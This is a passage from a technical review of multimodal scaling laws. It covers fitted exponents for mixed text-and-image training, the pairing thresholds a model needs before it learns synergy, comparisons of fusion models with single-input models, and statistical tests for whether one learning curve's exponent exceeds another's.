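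The vision coefficients are also averages over different tasks. The single coefficient from text to vision, −0.583, covers both captions that follow an image and images that follow a caption. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the vision law separately for each, the coefficient was +0.400 for captions and −0.716 for images. With half the tokens text, the model learns captions as if it had 22 percent more data and images as if it had 30 percent less.

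The 2023 and 2026 laws agree in form when the interactions are weak. Khandelwal and colleagues show that averaging their laws for two modalities, mixed in equal parts, gives the average of the unimodal laws plus terms that shrink with N and D, much like the competition terms of 2023. Their version has no synergy constant. They argue that other modalities cannot change the loss that remains with unlimited data and model size in the target modality. This is convincing for data sets that have no examples in common, such as the unpaired speech and text in the 30-billion-parameter test, because a large enough model trained on enough text learns nothing more about text from recordings. For such data, S can only describe the range of the experiments, not a permanent gain. For paired data, where an image carries information about its caption, they accept that a constant would belong in the law.

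### The exponent of a summed loss

Many multimodal studies report one loss for the whole mixture, and that number follows its own rules. Suppose the reducible loss has two parts, R₁ and R₂, which fall as D^(−β₁) and D^(−β₂) while the proportions of the mixture stay fixed. Differentiating the logarithm of their sum gives the local exponent

β = (β₁R₁ + β₂R₂)/(R₁ + R₂)

This is the mean of the two exponents, weighted by each part's share of the remaining reducible loss. The part with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so its share falls and the mean moves toward the smaller exponent. The table shows this for two parts that start out equal, with exponents of 0.5 and 0.2.

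| Data, relative to the start | Part with exponent 0.5 | Part with exponent 0.2 | Sum | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The sum of two power laws is therefore not a power law unless the exponents are equal, though over a short range it looks like one. A researcher who measures this loss at 1, 10 and 100 times the starting data and fits a line without a floor gets an exponent of 0.30. The line predicts a reducible loss of 0.12 at 10,000 times the data, 28 percent below the true value of 0.17. If the researcher adds a floor to the formula, the curve passes through all three points, but its exponent of 0.37 is larger than the true local exponent anywhere in the range, and its floor of 0.16 does not exist. This curve predicts a loss of 0.22 at 10,000 times the data, a third too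 high.

The weights also depend on what is in the test set. The same trained models give an exponent of 0.44 if the fast part makes up 80 percent of the initial reducible loss, and 0.26 if it makes up 20 percent. Two groups could therefore report these different exponents even if their models learn identically. Fitting each modality's loss separately and adding the predictions is safer than fitting the sum.

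The exponent fitted to an averaged loss barely drifts when the separate exponents are nearly equal, as Shukor and colleagues found for captions, documents and plain text. In the 2026 fit, the exponents were 0.34 for text and 0.51 for vision, so the exponent of an averaged loss would drift toward 0.34.

### The claim that mixing cannot beat the unimodal exponents

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, turned a version of this weighted mean into a general limit. They write the loss of a system that combines language and vision as

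L = λL_text + (1 − λ)L_vision + Δ

where λ is the weight on text and Δ is an interaction that depends on the model size and on both amounts of data. Their proposition is that the scaling exponent of L always lies between the exponents of the two unimodal models. Combining modalities could then never produce a steeper curve than the better of the two gives alone.

The exponent in the proposition describes growth in model size, N, with the data held constant. The same reasoning would apply to a data exponent only if both amounts of data grew in proportion. The larger problem is that the proposition puts no limit on Δ. When Δ is zero, the claim follows from the weighted mean, which can't lie outside the values it averages. But for other values of Δ, the accompanying argument only describes how competition between modalities might arise. If both unimodal losses fall as N^(−0.2), Δ falls as N^(−0.8),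 and Δ starts out as large as the other two terms together, the exponent is initially 0.5, well above the supposed maximum of 0.2. After a hundredfold increase in N, it is still 0.24. The competition terms in the 2023 law also have this power-law form, with their own exponents.

A negative interaction can also break the limit. If the unimodal losses average 1.0 and fall with an exponent of 0.3, subtracting a synergy constant of 0.2 lowers the loss to 0.8 and raises its exponent to 0.375.

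The proposition also assumes that each unimodal loss is a power law without a floor. With floors, the slope of the total loss is the weighted mean multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, just as a single curve's slope is its exponent multiplied by that share. The slope can then be lower than both unimodal exponents. It can therefore fall outside the interval at either end.

A weaker claim still holds when every part of the loss is positive and shrinks as a power law. The slowest part eventually dominates, so the exponent of the sum approaches the smallest exponent. A multimodal curve can be steeper than both unimodal ones for a long stretch, perhaps for as long as there is data to train on, but competition terms cannot keep it steeper forever. This argument does not cover a modality that changes what the model can predict at all, which happens when the answer depends on both inputs.

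### What native multimodal models show about the mixture

Native multimodal pretraining means training one model from scratch on text and images together, rather than attaching an image encoder to an already trained language model. Several groups have varied the mixture in such models and checked whether the fitted constants change. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, the most of any of these studies. Varying the proportions of captions, documents and plain text changed their data exponent by less than 0.02, which is smaller than the difference between most pairs of studies that fit the same modality. However, all of their mixtures contained images.

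Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, followed how the best use of a computing budget changes with the mixture. They trained sparse models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion text tokens, and added 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 multimodal tokens for each text token. If the best model size grows as the budget to the power a, the standard formula gives

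a = β/(α + β)

so a change in a reveals a change in the ratio of the data exponent to the size exponent. For the text loss, a stayed near 0.65 in every mixture. For the loss on image-and-text data, it fell from 0.686 to 0.622 as the ratio rose from 0.1 to 0.3, which takes β/α from about 2.2 to about 1.6.

That shift is only weak evidence against a law whose exponents don't depend on the mixture. The runs with a ratio of 0.3 contain three times as many multimodal tokens as those with 0.1, so the fits cover different parts of the curve. The same group also later applied two standard estimation methods to a single set of runs and got an a of 0.65 with one and 0.58 with the other, a gap about as large as the shift.

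The July study also calculated that models trained on the three mixtures need 4.7, 9.8 and 16.9 percent more compute than a text-only model to match its text loss. These increases are smaller than the 10, 20 and 30 percent that processing the added tokens takes. Wu and colleagues obtained the smaller figures by fitting all the mixtures with one shared floor and one shared exponent, so each mixture could only shift the curve sideways. As with the 2026 law, this method cannot show whether the exponent changes.

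The mixed models reached a given text loss with 5 to 10 percent less text compute than the text-only model. This contradicts the interference Khandelwal and colleagues found. At a ratio of 0.3, non-text tokens make up 23 percent of the total, and their vision-to-text transfer coefficient implies that 88 percent of the text data would be effective. The results probably differ because the two groups train their models for different tasks. Khandelwal's models have to predict image tokens, which takes up capacity. The models in the July study read images but predict only text, so the extra data did them little harm.

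Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, separated the effect of images from that of the accompanying text. They trained pairs of models at six sizes on the same 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens. One model in each pair received the images, and the other received blank padding in their place, with the same captions, order and settings. The images made almost no difference to how well the models learned plain text. Both compute exponents were 0.198, the floors were 1.829 and 1.831, and the paired losses differed by at most 0.13 percent. The saving in the July study must therefore have come from something else in the multimodal data, most likely the additional text in captions and documents.

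Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared two ways of feeding images to 11 sparse models with up to 2.4 billion active parameters. One used an image encoder pretrained on a large collection of pictures, and the other passed raw image patches straight to the language model. The plain-text loss again scaled almost identically, with compute exponents of 0.0973 and 0.0979. On multimodal data, the models without an encoder had a higher loss throughout the measured range, but it fell faster as compute increased. At the largest fitted budget, they needed about 1.6 times as much compute to match the others. Extrapolating, the group expects the two losses to be equal at about 6 × 10^21 operations. The models without an encoder are already close to the others on science and mathematics problems, where the pictures are mostly diagrams and symbols,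 but far behind on captioning.

The faster improvement need not mean a larger exponent. The encoder was pretrained on images that the count of training tokens leaves out. If that pretraining is worth s tokens of joint training, the data term is B/(D + s)^β, and its local exponent is β·D/(D + s), which is half of β at D = s. Two models with the same true exponent would then show different slopes if only one had uncounted pretraining. Chen's group fitted compute-optimal curves without such a term, so their results do not show whether the faster improvement comes from a larger exponent or from uncounted pretraining.

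Compute exponents such as 0.097 and 0.198 describe growth in model size and data together, and they are always smaller than β. When each compute budget is split optimally between model size and data, the compute exponent is αβ/(α + β), and dividing it by 1 − a recovers the data exponent. The table applies this conversion to the plain-text loss in the 2026 studies.

| Study | Exponent of the best model size, a | Compute exponent | Implied data exponent |
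|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.097 | 0.17 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Wu and colleagues, lowest point of the training curves | 0.58 | 0.198 | 0.47 |
| Wu and colleagues, best size at fixed compute | 0.65 | 0.198 | 0.56 |

The conversion is rough, because the groups count model size differently and fit different floors. Still, the converted text exponents range from 0.17 to 0.56 across three sets of sparse models trained on mixtures of text and images within a few months of each other. Within each study, changing the images, the encoder or the proportions moved the text exponents by a few hundredths at most. We can therefore learn almost nothing about mixing by comparing a multimodal model from one study with a text-only model from another.

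The best evidence that a second modality can steepen a loss curve comes from *More Than Seeing*, which compares matched pairs of models on the captions and documents that accompany images. The models given the images had a lower loss than those given blanks, and the gap grew from 3.4 to 8.1 percent as compute rose 24-fold, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.26. This makes the total-loss curve of the models with images steeper by 0.01 to 0.02 in the exponent, which is considerable because language models' total loss typically falls with a compute exponent of only about 0.05.

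A larger β could widen the relative gap between the model given pictures and the model given blank inputs, but so could a lower loss floor combined with a larger prefactor. Pictures carry information about their captions, which lowers the floor for a model that receives them, but the model also has more to learn before it can use that information. Its curve would therefore start close to the blank-input model's and then pull away, even if both had the same β. A constant absolute gap in loss would not explain the result, because the relative gap would then grow only as fast as the loss fell, and the loss would have had to drop by more than half. To distinguish a steeper exponent from a lower floor, researchers would have to fit both constants separately for each condition, over a range wide enough to see the curves bend.

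## Tasks that need two inputs together: paired data and delayed learning

Adding another modality to a generative model mostly shifts its learning curves up or down. A labelled task whose answer depends on two inputs at once can produce a curve with a different shape, where the loss stays at the guessing level until the model has trained on enough examples containing both inputs, then falls. The fitted exponent therefore depends on which part of the curve the researchers measured.

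### Four kinds of information

Suppose a model sees a picture of one digit, hears a recording of another, and has to give the last digit of their sum. If the picture shows a 7 and the recording is equally likely to contain any digit, all ten answers are equally likely. The recording alone is just as uninformative, but the two together determine the answer. Synergy is information that only the combination of inputs provides.

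Shared information is present in both inputs, as when the picture and the recording contain the same digit and the model has to name it. Each input can also carry unique information, as when the model has to name the digit in the picture and the recording is about something else. For two inputs X₁ and X₂ and a label Y, the total is

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

where I is how much seeing both inputs reduces the uncertainty about the label, R is the shared part, U₁ and U₂ are the unique parts, and S is the synergy.

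Training one model on each input and one on both is not enough to separate the four parts. For example, in Ma and Narayanan's VQA task, which is to answer a question about a photograph, a model that uses only the frequency of each answer has a loss of 4.828 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). The limiting loss is 4.169 with photographs alone, 2.683 with questions alone and 2.411 with both. Photographs alone therefore reduce the loss by 0.659 nats and questions alone by 2.145, a total of 2.804, but the two together reduce it by only 2.417. Adding the separate reductions counts the shared part (R) twice and leaves out the synergy (S), so R exceeds S by 0.387 nats, but these losses don't determine either one separately.

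To measure S itself, Ma and Narayanan shuffled the questions among examples with the same most common answer, which breaks the link between a question and its photograph. The loss rose from 2.411 to 2.556, so they put the synergy at 0.144 nats, only 6 percent of the information in this task. The rest is 0.531 nats shared, 0.127 unique to the photographs and 1.614 unique to the questions.

The limiting loss for photographs is the value that a fitted curve approaches as the training data grows. At 256,000 examples, the curve gives a photograph-only model a loss of about 4.83, no better than predicting from answer frequencies alone. The estimates of shared information and of information unique to photographs therefore depend on a long extrapolation, but the synergy estimate does not.

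### Three tasks, with the pairing varied

The digits task contains all four kinds of information in equal amounts. Each example has a picture containing four digits, a recording containing four digits, and a four-digit label. The first label digit comes from the picture, the second comes from the recording, and the third appears in both. The fourth is the last digit of the sum of the picture's fourth digit and the recording's fourth digit. Ma and Narayanan corrupted a tenth of the label digits at random, so the loss per digit can't fall below 0.545. In NLVR2, the model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. A model given only the sentence or only the photographs never does better than guessing, and Ma and Narayanan treated all the information as synergy.

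| Task | Runs | Exponent, pictures alone | Exponent, sound or words alone | Synergy's share of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 408 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 25% |
| VQA | over 3,600 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 6% |
| NLVR2 | 1,010 | none | none | 100% |

The unimodal exponents cannot be compared directly with a multimodal one. On digits, the fitted floors are 0.573 and 0.587, close to the 0.545 that the corrupted labels cause. A model with one input could not reach floors that low if the score included the digits it can only guess, so these exponents must describe only the digits that one input determines. On NLVR2, the unimodal loss is about ln 2, or 0.693, at every dataset size, so there is no slope to fit.

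The experiments varied the pairing fraction,

p = 2nₚ/(D₁ + D₂)

where nₚ is the number of pairs and D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of examples containing each modality. Take 32,000 photographs and 32,000 questions. At p = 1 they form 32,000 pairs. At p = 0.5 there are 16,000 pairs, 16,000 photographs without a question and 16,000 questions without a photograph. At p = 0 no question comes with a photograph. Earlier studies had added plain text to a set of image-text pairs, which lowers p but also adds data, so nobody could tell the two effects apart.

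When an input was missing, the model received a learned placeholder and a flag marking the gap. Every unpaired example had its own label, so the set with p = 0 had twice as many labels as the set with p = 1, which favours unpaired data. All runs with the same amount of data took the same number of training steps, and test examples always contained both inputs.

### Only pairs teach synergy, and only past a threshold

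More pairing lowered the loss on all three tasks. VQA accuracy rose from 37 percent with no pairs to 42 percent with the first 4,000 pairs and 49 percent with full pairing.

Some of that first jump comes from the model learning to handle two inputs at once, rather than from synergy. A model trained without pairs has never received two inputs together, but the test always gives it two. To check this on the digits task, Ma and Narayanan hid the irrelevant input at test time. Pairing then made no difference to accuracy on the label digits that a single input determines, and it slightly lowered accuracy on the shared digit, probably because the model had learned to rely on both inputs. From about 8,000 pairs onward, the model did equally well on the single-input digits whether or not it also received the irrelevant input. Training on pairs therefore teaches the model to use what it learned from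 unpaired data when both inputs are present, as well as teaching it synergy.

Unpaired data did not help models learn synergy in any of the experiments. Adding 24,000 pictures or recordings to a digits set with 8,000 of each cut the loss from 1.26 to 1.10, but the loss on the sum digit did not change. On NLVR2, extra unpaired data had no effect. On VQA, where most of the information is in the questions, 124,000 extra questions lowered the loss by 0.92 nats when the model was trained on 128 pairs and by 1.20 nats when it was trained on 4,000.

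The sum digit also behaved differently as the pairs increased. Its loss stayed at the guessing level and then dropped, while the loss on the other three digits fell from the start. Ma and Narayanan summarise the threshold as

n* = max(2,900, 40,000/k)

where k is the number of passes over the data. The model needs at least 2,900 different pairs, and it needs to meet pairs about 40,000 times in all. On NLVR2 the threshold varied from run to run, with a median of 2,552 pairs. Their fitted distribution implies that about 16 percent of runs get past guessing with 1,000 pairs, 68 percent with 4,000 and 97 percent with 16,000.

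Even these tasks can need far more than a few thousand pairs. With 32,000 examples of each modality and k = 40, the formula gives 2,900 pairs, but the main network, which was convolutional, first beat guessing on the sum digit at 32,000. A transformer first did so at 24,000 pairs and a plain fully connected network at 16,000. The threshold also depended on the sum digit's weight in the loss. With 64,000 examples of each modality, it was about 40,000 pairs when the sum digit made up a quarter of the loss, 20,000 at half and 12,000 at three quarters.

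The order of the data also mattered. When all the pairs came first, the model learned the sums and then forgot them. The loss on the sum digit fell by 0.15 nats when the pairs came last and by 0.60 when they were mixed in throughout. Hestness and colleagues found that network design hardly changes the exponent of a word-prediction model, but it changes this threshold by a factor of two.

### What a power law makes of a delayed curve

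Ma and Narayanan model the synergy part of the loss as

L_S = B_S/(1 + (nₚ/n*)^γ)

With few pairs, the loss stays near B_S, and far beyond n* it falls as a power law with exponent γ. Suppose n* is 3,000 and γ is 1.5. Researchers train models at three dataset sizes, each double the last, and fit a straight line to the losses on logarithmic axes.

| Pairs in the three runs | Fitted exponent | Data needed to halve the loss |
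|---|---|---|
| 250 to 1,000 | 0.11 | about 550 times |
| 1,000 to 4,000 | 0.55 | 3.6 times |
| 4,000 to 16,000 | 1.20 | 1.8 times |
| 16,000 to 64,000 | 1.45 | 1.6 times |

All four rows describe the same model on the same task. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 pairs would conclude that more data barely helps, even though it becomes very useful soon after that point. The fitted exponent rises with the amount of data, whereas a floor makes the slope of an ordinary power law fall. A slope that steepens with more data is therefore a useful sign of a threshold, unless poor tuning at the smaller sizes has flattened the start of the curve.

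A task that mixes synergy with other information is harder to diagnose, because the loss falls, levels off and then falls again. On the digits task, a model that has learned everything except the sums has an average loss of about 0.98 (three digits at 0.545 and one at ln 10, or 2.303). If we fitted a power law with a floor to runs on that plateau, it would estimate the floor at about 0.98. The true floor is 0.545, but the loss only falls the remaining 0.44 nats past the threshold. Dropping the smallest training sets, as Partin and colleagues did, doesn't help, because the plateau comes after normal improvement.

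Averaging over seeds also hides the threshold. If each NLVR2 run drops abruptly but at a different number of pairs, the average loss declines smoothly between about 1,000 and 16,000 pairs and can look like a power law, although no single run follows one. Plotting the runs separately, or the share of runs that did better than chance at each size, would show where the drops occur.

### A law with four terms

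Ma and Narayanan replace the single data term with one for each kind of information:

L = E_N + L_R + L_U₁ + L_U₂ + L_S

E_N is the floor for a model of fixed size. Each of the other terms shrinks only with data relevant to it. The unique parts depend on D₁ and D₂, the synergy on nₚ, and the shared part on D₁ + κD₂, where κ is the relative usefulness of the second modality. Each of these terms is initially modelled as a shifted power law, which stays finite when there is no data.

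They tried four modifications in every combination, which gave 16 versions of the law. One uses the same exponent for all four terms. Another gives the synergy term its threshold, and a third fixes the relative sizes of the terms from the measured information. The last discounts unpaired examples until there are enough pairs, replacing D with

D − (1 − λ)·u·m/(nₚ + m)

where u is the number of unpaired examples, λ is the worth of one when there are no pairs, and m is the number of pairs that removes half the discount.

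The older laws extended for comparison cannot represent this. If a law adds one curve for photographs and another for questions, an extra photograph is worth the same however many questions there are. If it pools the two, each extra example makes the next one less valuable. With a threshold, each added pair can be worth more than the last, as it is in the example above until there are about 1,000 pairs.

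The best older law, the one from Aghajanyan's group with a term for the pairing fraction p, has 8 fitted constants. The table compares it with the version of the four-term law that best predicted the loss at full pairing. That version has 12 constants. To test predictions at full pairing, Ma and Narayanan fitted each law to runs with p below 0.5 and predicted the loss at p = 1. To test predictions for larger training sets, they fitted each law to runs with less than half the maximum data and predicted the loss of the remaining runs.

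| Task | Full pairing, older law | Full pairing, four-term law | Larger sets, older law | Larger sets, four-term law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 20.4% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 9.3% |
| VQA | 5.0% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| NLVR2 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Average error | 10.4% | 3.2% | 5.1% | 4.5% |

The four-term law is clearly better at predicting the effect of full pairing. Much of its average advantage comes from digits, an artificial task with exactly the four parts that the law assumes, but it also did better on both real tasks. The 3.2 percent error is optimistic because it is the best of 16 versions on the same test, and the median version had an error of 9.3 percent. Still, all four versions that included both the threshold and the discount on unpaired data had errors between 3.2 and 4.7 percent, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance in selecting the best version.

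The newer law has almost no advantage in extrapolating to larger training sets, which is the main use of a data exponent. Its average error there is 4.5 percent, against 5.1 percent for the older law, and all of that improvement comes from digits and NLVR2. The older law did better on VQA and was slightly ahead on average over the two real tasks, with an error of 1.9 percent against 2.2. A law with more constants can fit the effect of pairing more closely without being much better at predicting the effect of doubling the data.

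The law can also help a developer choose what fraction of the data to pair when pairs cost more than single inputs. Full pairing was always best on NLVR2, but on digits and VQA the best fraction dropped well below 1 once a pair cost two or three times as much as unpaired data.

These results all come from small, labelled data sets, with at most 256,000 examples of each modality and one model size per task in the main experiments. The four kinds of information are defined relative to a label, but a generative model that learns to continue a stream of text and image tokens has no single label. Ma and Narayanan did not test whether the same thresholds apply to such a model.

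### Whether a second input helps more as data grow

If neither error curve has a floor, the ratio of the simpler model's error to the multimodal model's stays constant as data grows when their exponents are equal, and rises steadily when the multimodal model's exponent is larger. Several studies have compared fusion with a simpler model at different amounts of data, and their results differ on how the gap changes.

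Ait Ouahmed, Arnouts and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodality for improved CNN photometric redshifts*, estimated the redshifts of galaxies (how far their light has stretched, which indicates distance) from images in nine colour bands. A network that processed pairs of neighbouring bands in separate streams and merged them later had a typical error 10 percent lower than a network that took in all nine images together. The improvement was about the same when they trained on 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the data.

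That suggests a lower prefactor with an unchanged exponent, but the range is only 2.5-fold. If the improvement had grown from 9 to 11 percent over that range, the exponents would have differed by only 0.024, which such a comparison would easily miss. Both networks also received the same nine images, so the study tests a way of combining inputs and provides little evidence on whether a second input steepens the curve.

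The biobank experiments in *Fusion or Confusion?* are the kind of result people often have in mind when they expect fusion to help at scale. The table gives AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing. For UK Biobank, the outcome is death within ten years.

| Health data set | Examples | Kinds of input | Best single input | Simple fusion model |
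|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC Symile | 10,345 | 3 | 0.645 | 0.632 |
| INSPECT | 22,449 | 2 | 0.657 | 0.656 |
| MIMIC HAIM | 45,050 | 2 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| UK Biobank | 488,131 | 23 | 0.756 | 0.796 |

Fusion won on only one small set and on the largest, UK Biobank. The small set was 7,442 clips of actors expressing emotions, where fusion classified 67 percent correctly against 61 percent from sound alone. The win on UK Biobank fits the idea that fusion's benefit grows with data, but that set also has far more kinds of input than the others. The team varied only the number of inputs, and the fusion model led by 0.034 with 8 kinds of input, 0.054 with 16 and 0.040 with 23. Training the same models on random subsets of the biobank's participants would settle whether the benefit grows with the number of people, but the team did not do this.

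Huang, Du and colleagues (2021) ran an earlier, more direct test in *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*. They trained classifiers to recognise emotions in acted conversations, using either the words alone or the words with sound and video. With all 13,200 training examples, adding sound and video raised accuracy by 4.0 points, from 49.9 to 53.9 percent. The gain was 2.5 points with a tenth of the data and 0.8 with a hundredth. The gain seems to grow with more data, but the results at a tenth of the data varied by 1.3 to 1.5 points between runs, so the growth from 2.5 to 4.0 could be partly chance.

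Their theory explains why the gain might grow. Adding an input lets the model fit the training data better, but it also gives the model more ways to be wrong. The added inputs are worth using if the improvement in training loss exceeds

√(C₂/m) − √(C₁/m)

where m is the number of examples and C₁ and C₂ measure the complexity of the models with fewer and more inputs. This cost halves each time the data quadruple, so an input that hurts on a small set can help on a large one.

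The opposite pattern also occurs. In a small artificial test, *Few-Shot Multimodal Medical Imaging* (Mohsin and Abdulrashid, 2025) combined simulated scans with three patient measurements. Fusion was 16 points more accurate than scans alone with 5 examples per class, but 3 points less accurate with 40. Fitting a power law to those two sizes gives error exponents of 0.66 for scans alone and 0.15 for fusion. The data are too few and too artificial to be strong evidence, but they show how a second input can reduce error when examples are scarce, yet lead to slower improvement as more are added.

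In *A Theory of Multimodal Learning* (2023), Lu works out when training on two inputs should need fewer examples, even if the model will later receive only one of them. The model first uses unlabelled pairs to learn to predict the second input from the first, then uses labelled pairs to learn the answer from both. At test time it fills in the missing input with its own prediction.

For paired data to help, the connection between the inputs must be learnable, and the task must be easier with both inputs than with one. Lu's example has a first input x, a second input y = θx with an unknown constant θ, and an answer sin(1/y). A single pair reveals θ, since θ = y/x, and this solves the problem. Without y, the learner has to find θ from x and the answers, and because sin(1/(θx)) oscillates ever faster as x approaches zero, many values of θ fit any sample. In this example, the term in the error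 bound that measures the difficulty of learning shrinks as 1/√n with n paired examples (an exponent of 0.5) and doesn't shrink without pairs (an exponent of 0).

These are worst-case guarantees for an artificial problem, and Lu notes that the theory assumes predictors smoother than deep networks. The bound also includes the misfit of the best available connection, which more data cannot reduce.

The theory does not cover the digit-sum task, because the digit in the picture gives no information about the digit in the recording. No number of unlabelled pairs would let a model predict one from the other. Lu's model can solve its problem after one pair because the second input is a simple function of the first. A model learning sums must use both digits every time, and in Ma and Narayanan's experiments it needed thousands of labelled pairs before its loss on the sum changed at all.

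## Testing whether one model's exponent is larger than another's

Suppose a text-only model and a model trained on text and images have the same test loss at the largest training size tried, but the multimodal model's curve is steeper on logarithmic axes. The multimodal model should then have the lower loss once both get more data. Branson, Cutillas and Bessant (2023), in *Comparison of multiple modalities for drug response prediction with learning curves*, make this argument for any two models in the power-law region, though they add that nobody can reliably tell when that region will end.

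When two models have the same loss at the largest dataset size measured, the one with the steeper curve will have lower loss at larger sizes if both power laws continue to hold. The same is true if both curves flatten towards the same floor, because the models then have the same reducible loss at the largest size measured, and the steeper curve must have the larger exponent. With no floor and exponents that differ by only 0.05, the steeper model's loss is 11 percent lower after a tenfold increase in data and 29 percent lower after a thousandfold increase.

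The weak point is the assumption that both models have the same floor. This is least likely to be true when comparing a unimodal model with a multimodal one, because the second input can lower the floor.

### A smaller exponent that wins

Let d be the number of training examples in thousands, and suppose the true curves are

- Model U: L = 0.10 + 0.30/d^0.5
- Model M: L = 0.04 + 0.36/d^0.3

U is the model from the earlier three-point example of curve fitting. M has a smaller exponent and a lower floor. Both models have the same losses at 1,000 and 100,000 examples, and the last column extends the straight line through those two points.

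| Examples | Loss of U | Loss of M | Power law without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 10,000 | 0.195 | 0.220 | 0.228 |
| 100,000 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 1 million | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.074 |
| 10 million | 0.103 | 0.063 | 0.042 |

At 10 million examples, M's loss is 39 percent lower than U's, but neither the average slopes nor the exponents predict this. Both curves have an average slope of −0.24 between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, so extrapolating a straight line predicts a tie. Fitting the floors correctly and comparing the exponents, 0.5 for U and 0.3 for M, would favor U.

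The slope at the end of the measured range does pick the right winner. At 100,000 examples it is −0.12 for U and −0.21 for M, because most of U's remaining loss is floor. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, recommend comparing models in this way. They fitted power laws with a floor to image classifiers and concluded that the floor, prefactor and exponent "cannot be meaningfully compared across curves", because a small change in the measurements moves all three together. They report two other numbers, the error at the full data size N and the data-reliance, which in the notation used here is

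R = 2β(L − E), evaluated at N

With k times as much data, the loss should fall by about R(1 − 1/√k). At 100,000 examples R is 0.030 for U and 0.054 for M, so four times the data should bring their losses to 0.115 and 0.103. The true values are 0.115 and 0.100. The approximation gets worse as k grows, and Hoiem and colleagues treat four times the largest fitted size as the limit for their own curves. When they refitted one classifier's curve to 100 sets of resampled errors, the error at N and the data-reliance were stable, but the predicted floor varied widely.

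They also found that large exponents tended to come with high floors. Viering and Loog cite three studies with evidence of this link. Part of the link is an artefact, because a higher fitted floor always steepens the rest of the curve, but part may be real. Hestness and colleagues fitted curves with a floor to two translation networks of the same design, and got an exponent of 0.36 for the one with 17 million parameters and 0.30 for the one with 48 million. The smaller network runs out of capacity sooner, so its larger exponent is no reason to prefer it for a big data set.

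### Where two curves cross

If neither curve has a floor, the curves meet where B_M/D^β_M equals B_U/D^β_U. Solving for D gives

D = (B_M/B_U)^(1/(β_M − β_U))

The ratio B_M/B_U is M's loss divided by U's at one unit of data. Suppose M's loss is 30 percent higher at that point and M has the larger exponent. In the last column of the table, one unit is a billion tokens.

| Gap between the exponents | Crossing point, in units of data | Crossing point, in tokens |
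|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 27 | 27 billion |
| 0.05 | 190 | 190 billion |
| 0.02 | 500,000 | 500 trillion |

The crossing point depends on a power with the gap between the exponents in its denominator, so a small error in the gap can move the crossing a long way. The refit of Hoffmann's language-model runs gave an exponent with a standard error of 0.02. If two exponents each had that standard error, and their errors were independent, a measured gap of 0.05 would have a standard error of 0.028. A gap one standard error larger would put the crossing at 29 units, and a gap one standard error smaller would put it at about 180,000. If the gap were two standard errors smaller, it would be negative and M would never catch up.

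The crossing point also depends on the ratio of the prefactors. Raising that ratio by 5 percent multiplies the crossing point by 2.7 if the gap between the exponents is 0.05, and by 11 if the gap is 0.02. It helps to use the middle of the measured range as the unit of data. The ratio is then one that the researchers have measured, and its error is nearly independent of the error in the gap.

The formula also fails when the floors differ. For U and M, it gives a single crossing at 400 examples, after which U would lead at every larger size. However, the full curves cross twice, at 1,000 and about 104,000 examples, and M leads after the second crossing. With unequal floors, researchers have to find the crossings numerically, and the accuracy of the result depends mostly on how well they know the floors.

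### Matching the two sets of runs

Researchers should train both models on the same examples and measure the same loss on the same test set, because no statistical test can make exponents for different kinds of token comparable. The cleanest unimodal baseline uses the multimodal examples with one input removed.

Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, compared models for tabular data, such as bank transactions and flight records. Most of their design would suit a multimodal comparison. From each of eight data sets, they cut nested training subsets that doubled from 10,000 rows to 5.12 million, plus one larger set of up to about 10 million. Every model got the same subsets and the same fixed test set. For most methods, they ran 100 tuning trials at each size, then trained with ten seeds.

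Their results add to the usual list the condition that the validation set, which researchers use to choose the settings, should resemble the test set. The test data in these tasks came from later periods or different sources than the training data. On three data sets, neural networks tuned on validation rows like the training data got worse on the test set as the training set grew beyond about a million rows, although they kept improving on such rows. When tuned on rows closer to the test data, they generally improved or levelled off. Two groups that choose different validation sets could therefore find curves that slope in opposite directions, even with the same network and training data.

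### Fitting shared and separate exponents

The next step is to fit both curves twice, once with a separate exponent for each model and once with a shared exponent. The floors and prefactors stay separate in both fits. If the shared fit is nearly as good, the data provide no evidence that the exponents differ.

Rubachev and colleagues compared shared and separate exponents for 71 curves from nine methods. Making the methods share one exponent per data set lowered the average R² by less than 0.01 on seven of the eight data sets, and by 0.029 on the eighth, a set of financial market records. They conclude that the methods scale similarly within most data sets. This agrees with Baidu's finding that a better model shifts the curve without changing its slope.

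Almost any falling curve has a high R², though, so the growth of the unexplained part is more informative. On the bank-fraud data, R² fell only from 0.993 to 0.985, but the unexplained share of the variation more than doubled, from 0.70 to 1.51 percent. That share grew by 42 percent on the market records and by 9 to 22 percent on the other six data sets. The fraud data are the clearest exception by this measure, and the methods may well have different exponents there.

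For two curves of seven points each, a fit with separate exponents has six constants and a fit with a shared exponent has five, which leaves the separate fit eight degrees of freedom. Under the standard F-test, the exponents differ significantly at the 5 percent level only if the sum of squared residuals is at least 66 percent larger in the shared fit. The test assumes independent errors of equal size, and nested subsets violate that assumption. Viering and Loog's doubts about Gaussian errors also apply to its p-values.

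### Shared or separate floors

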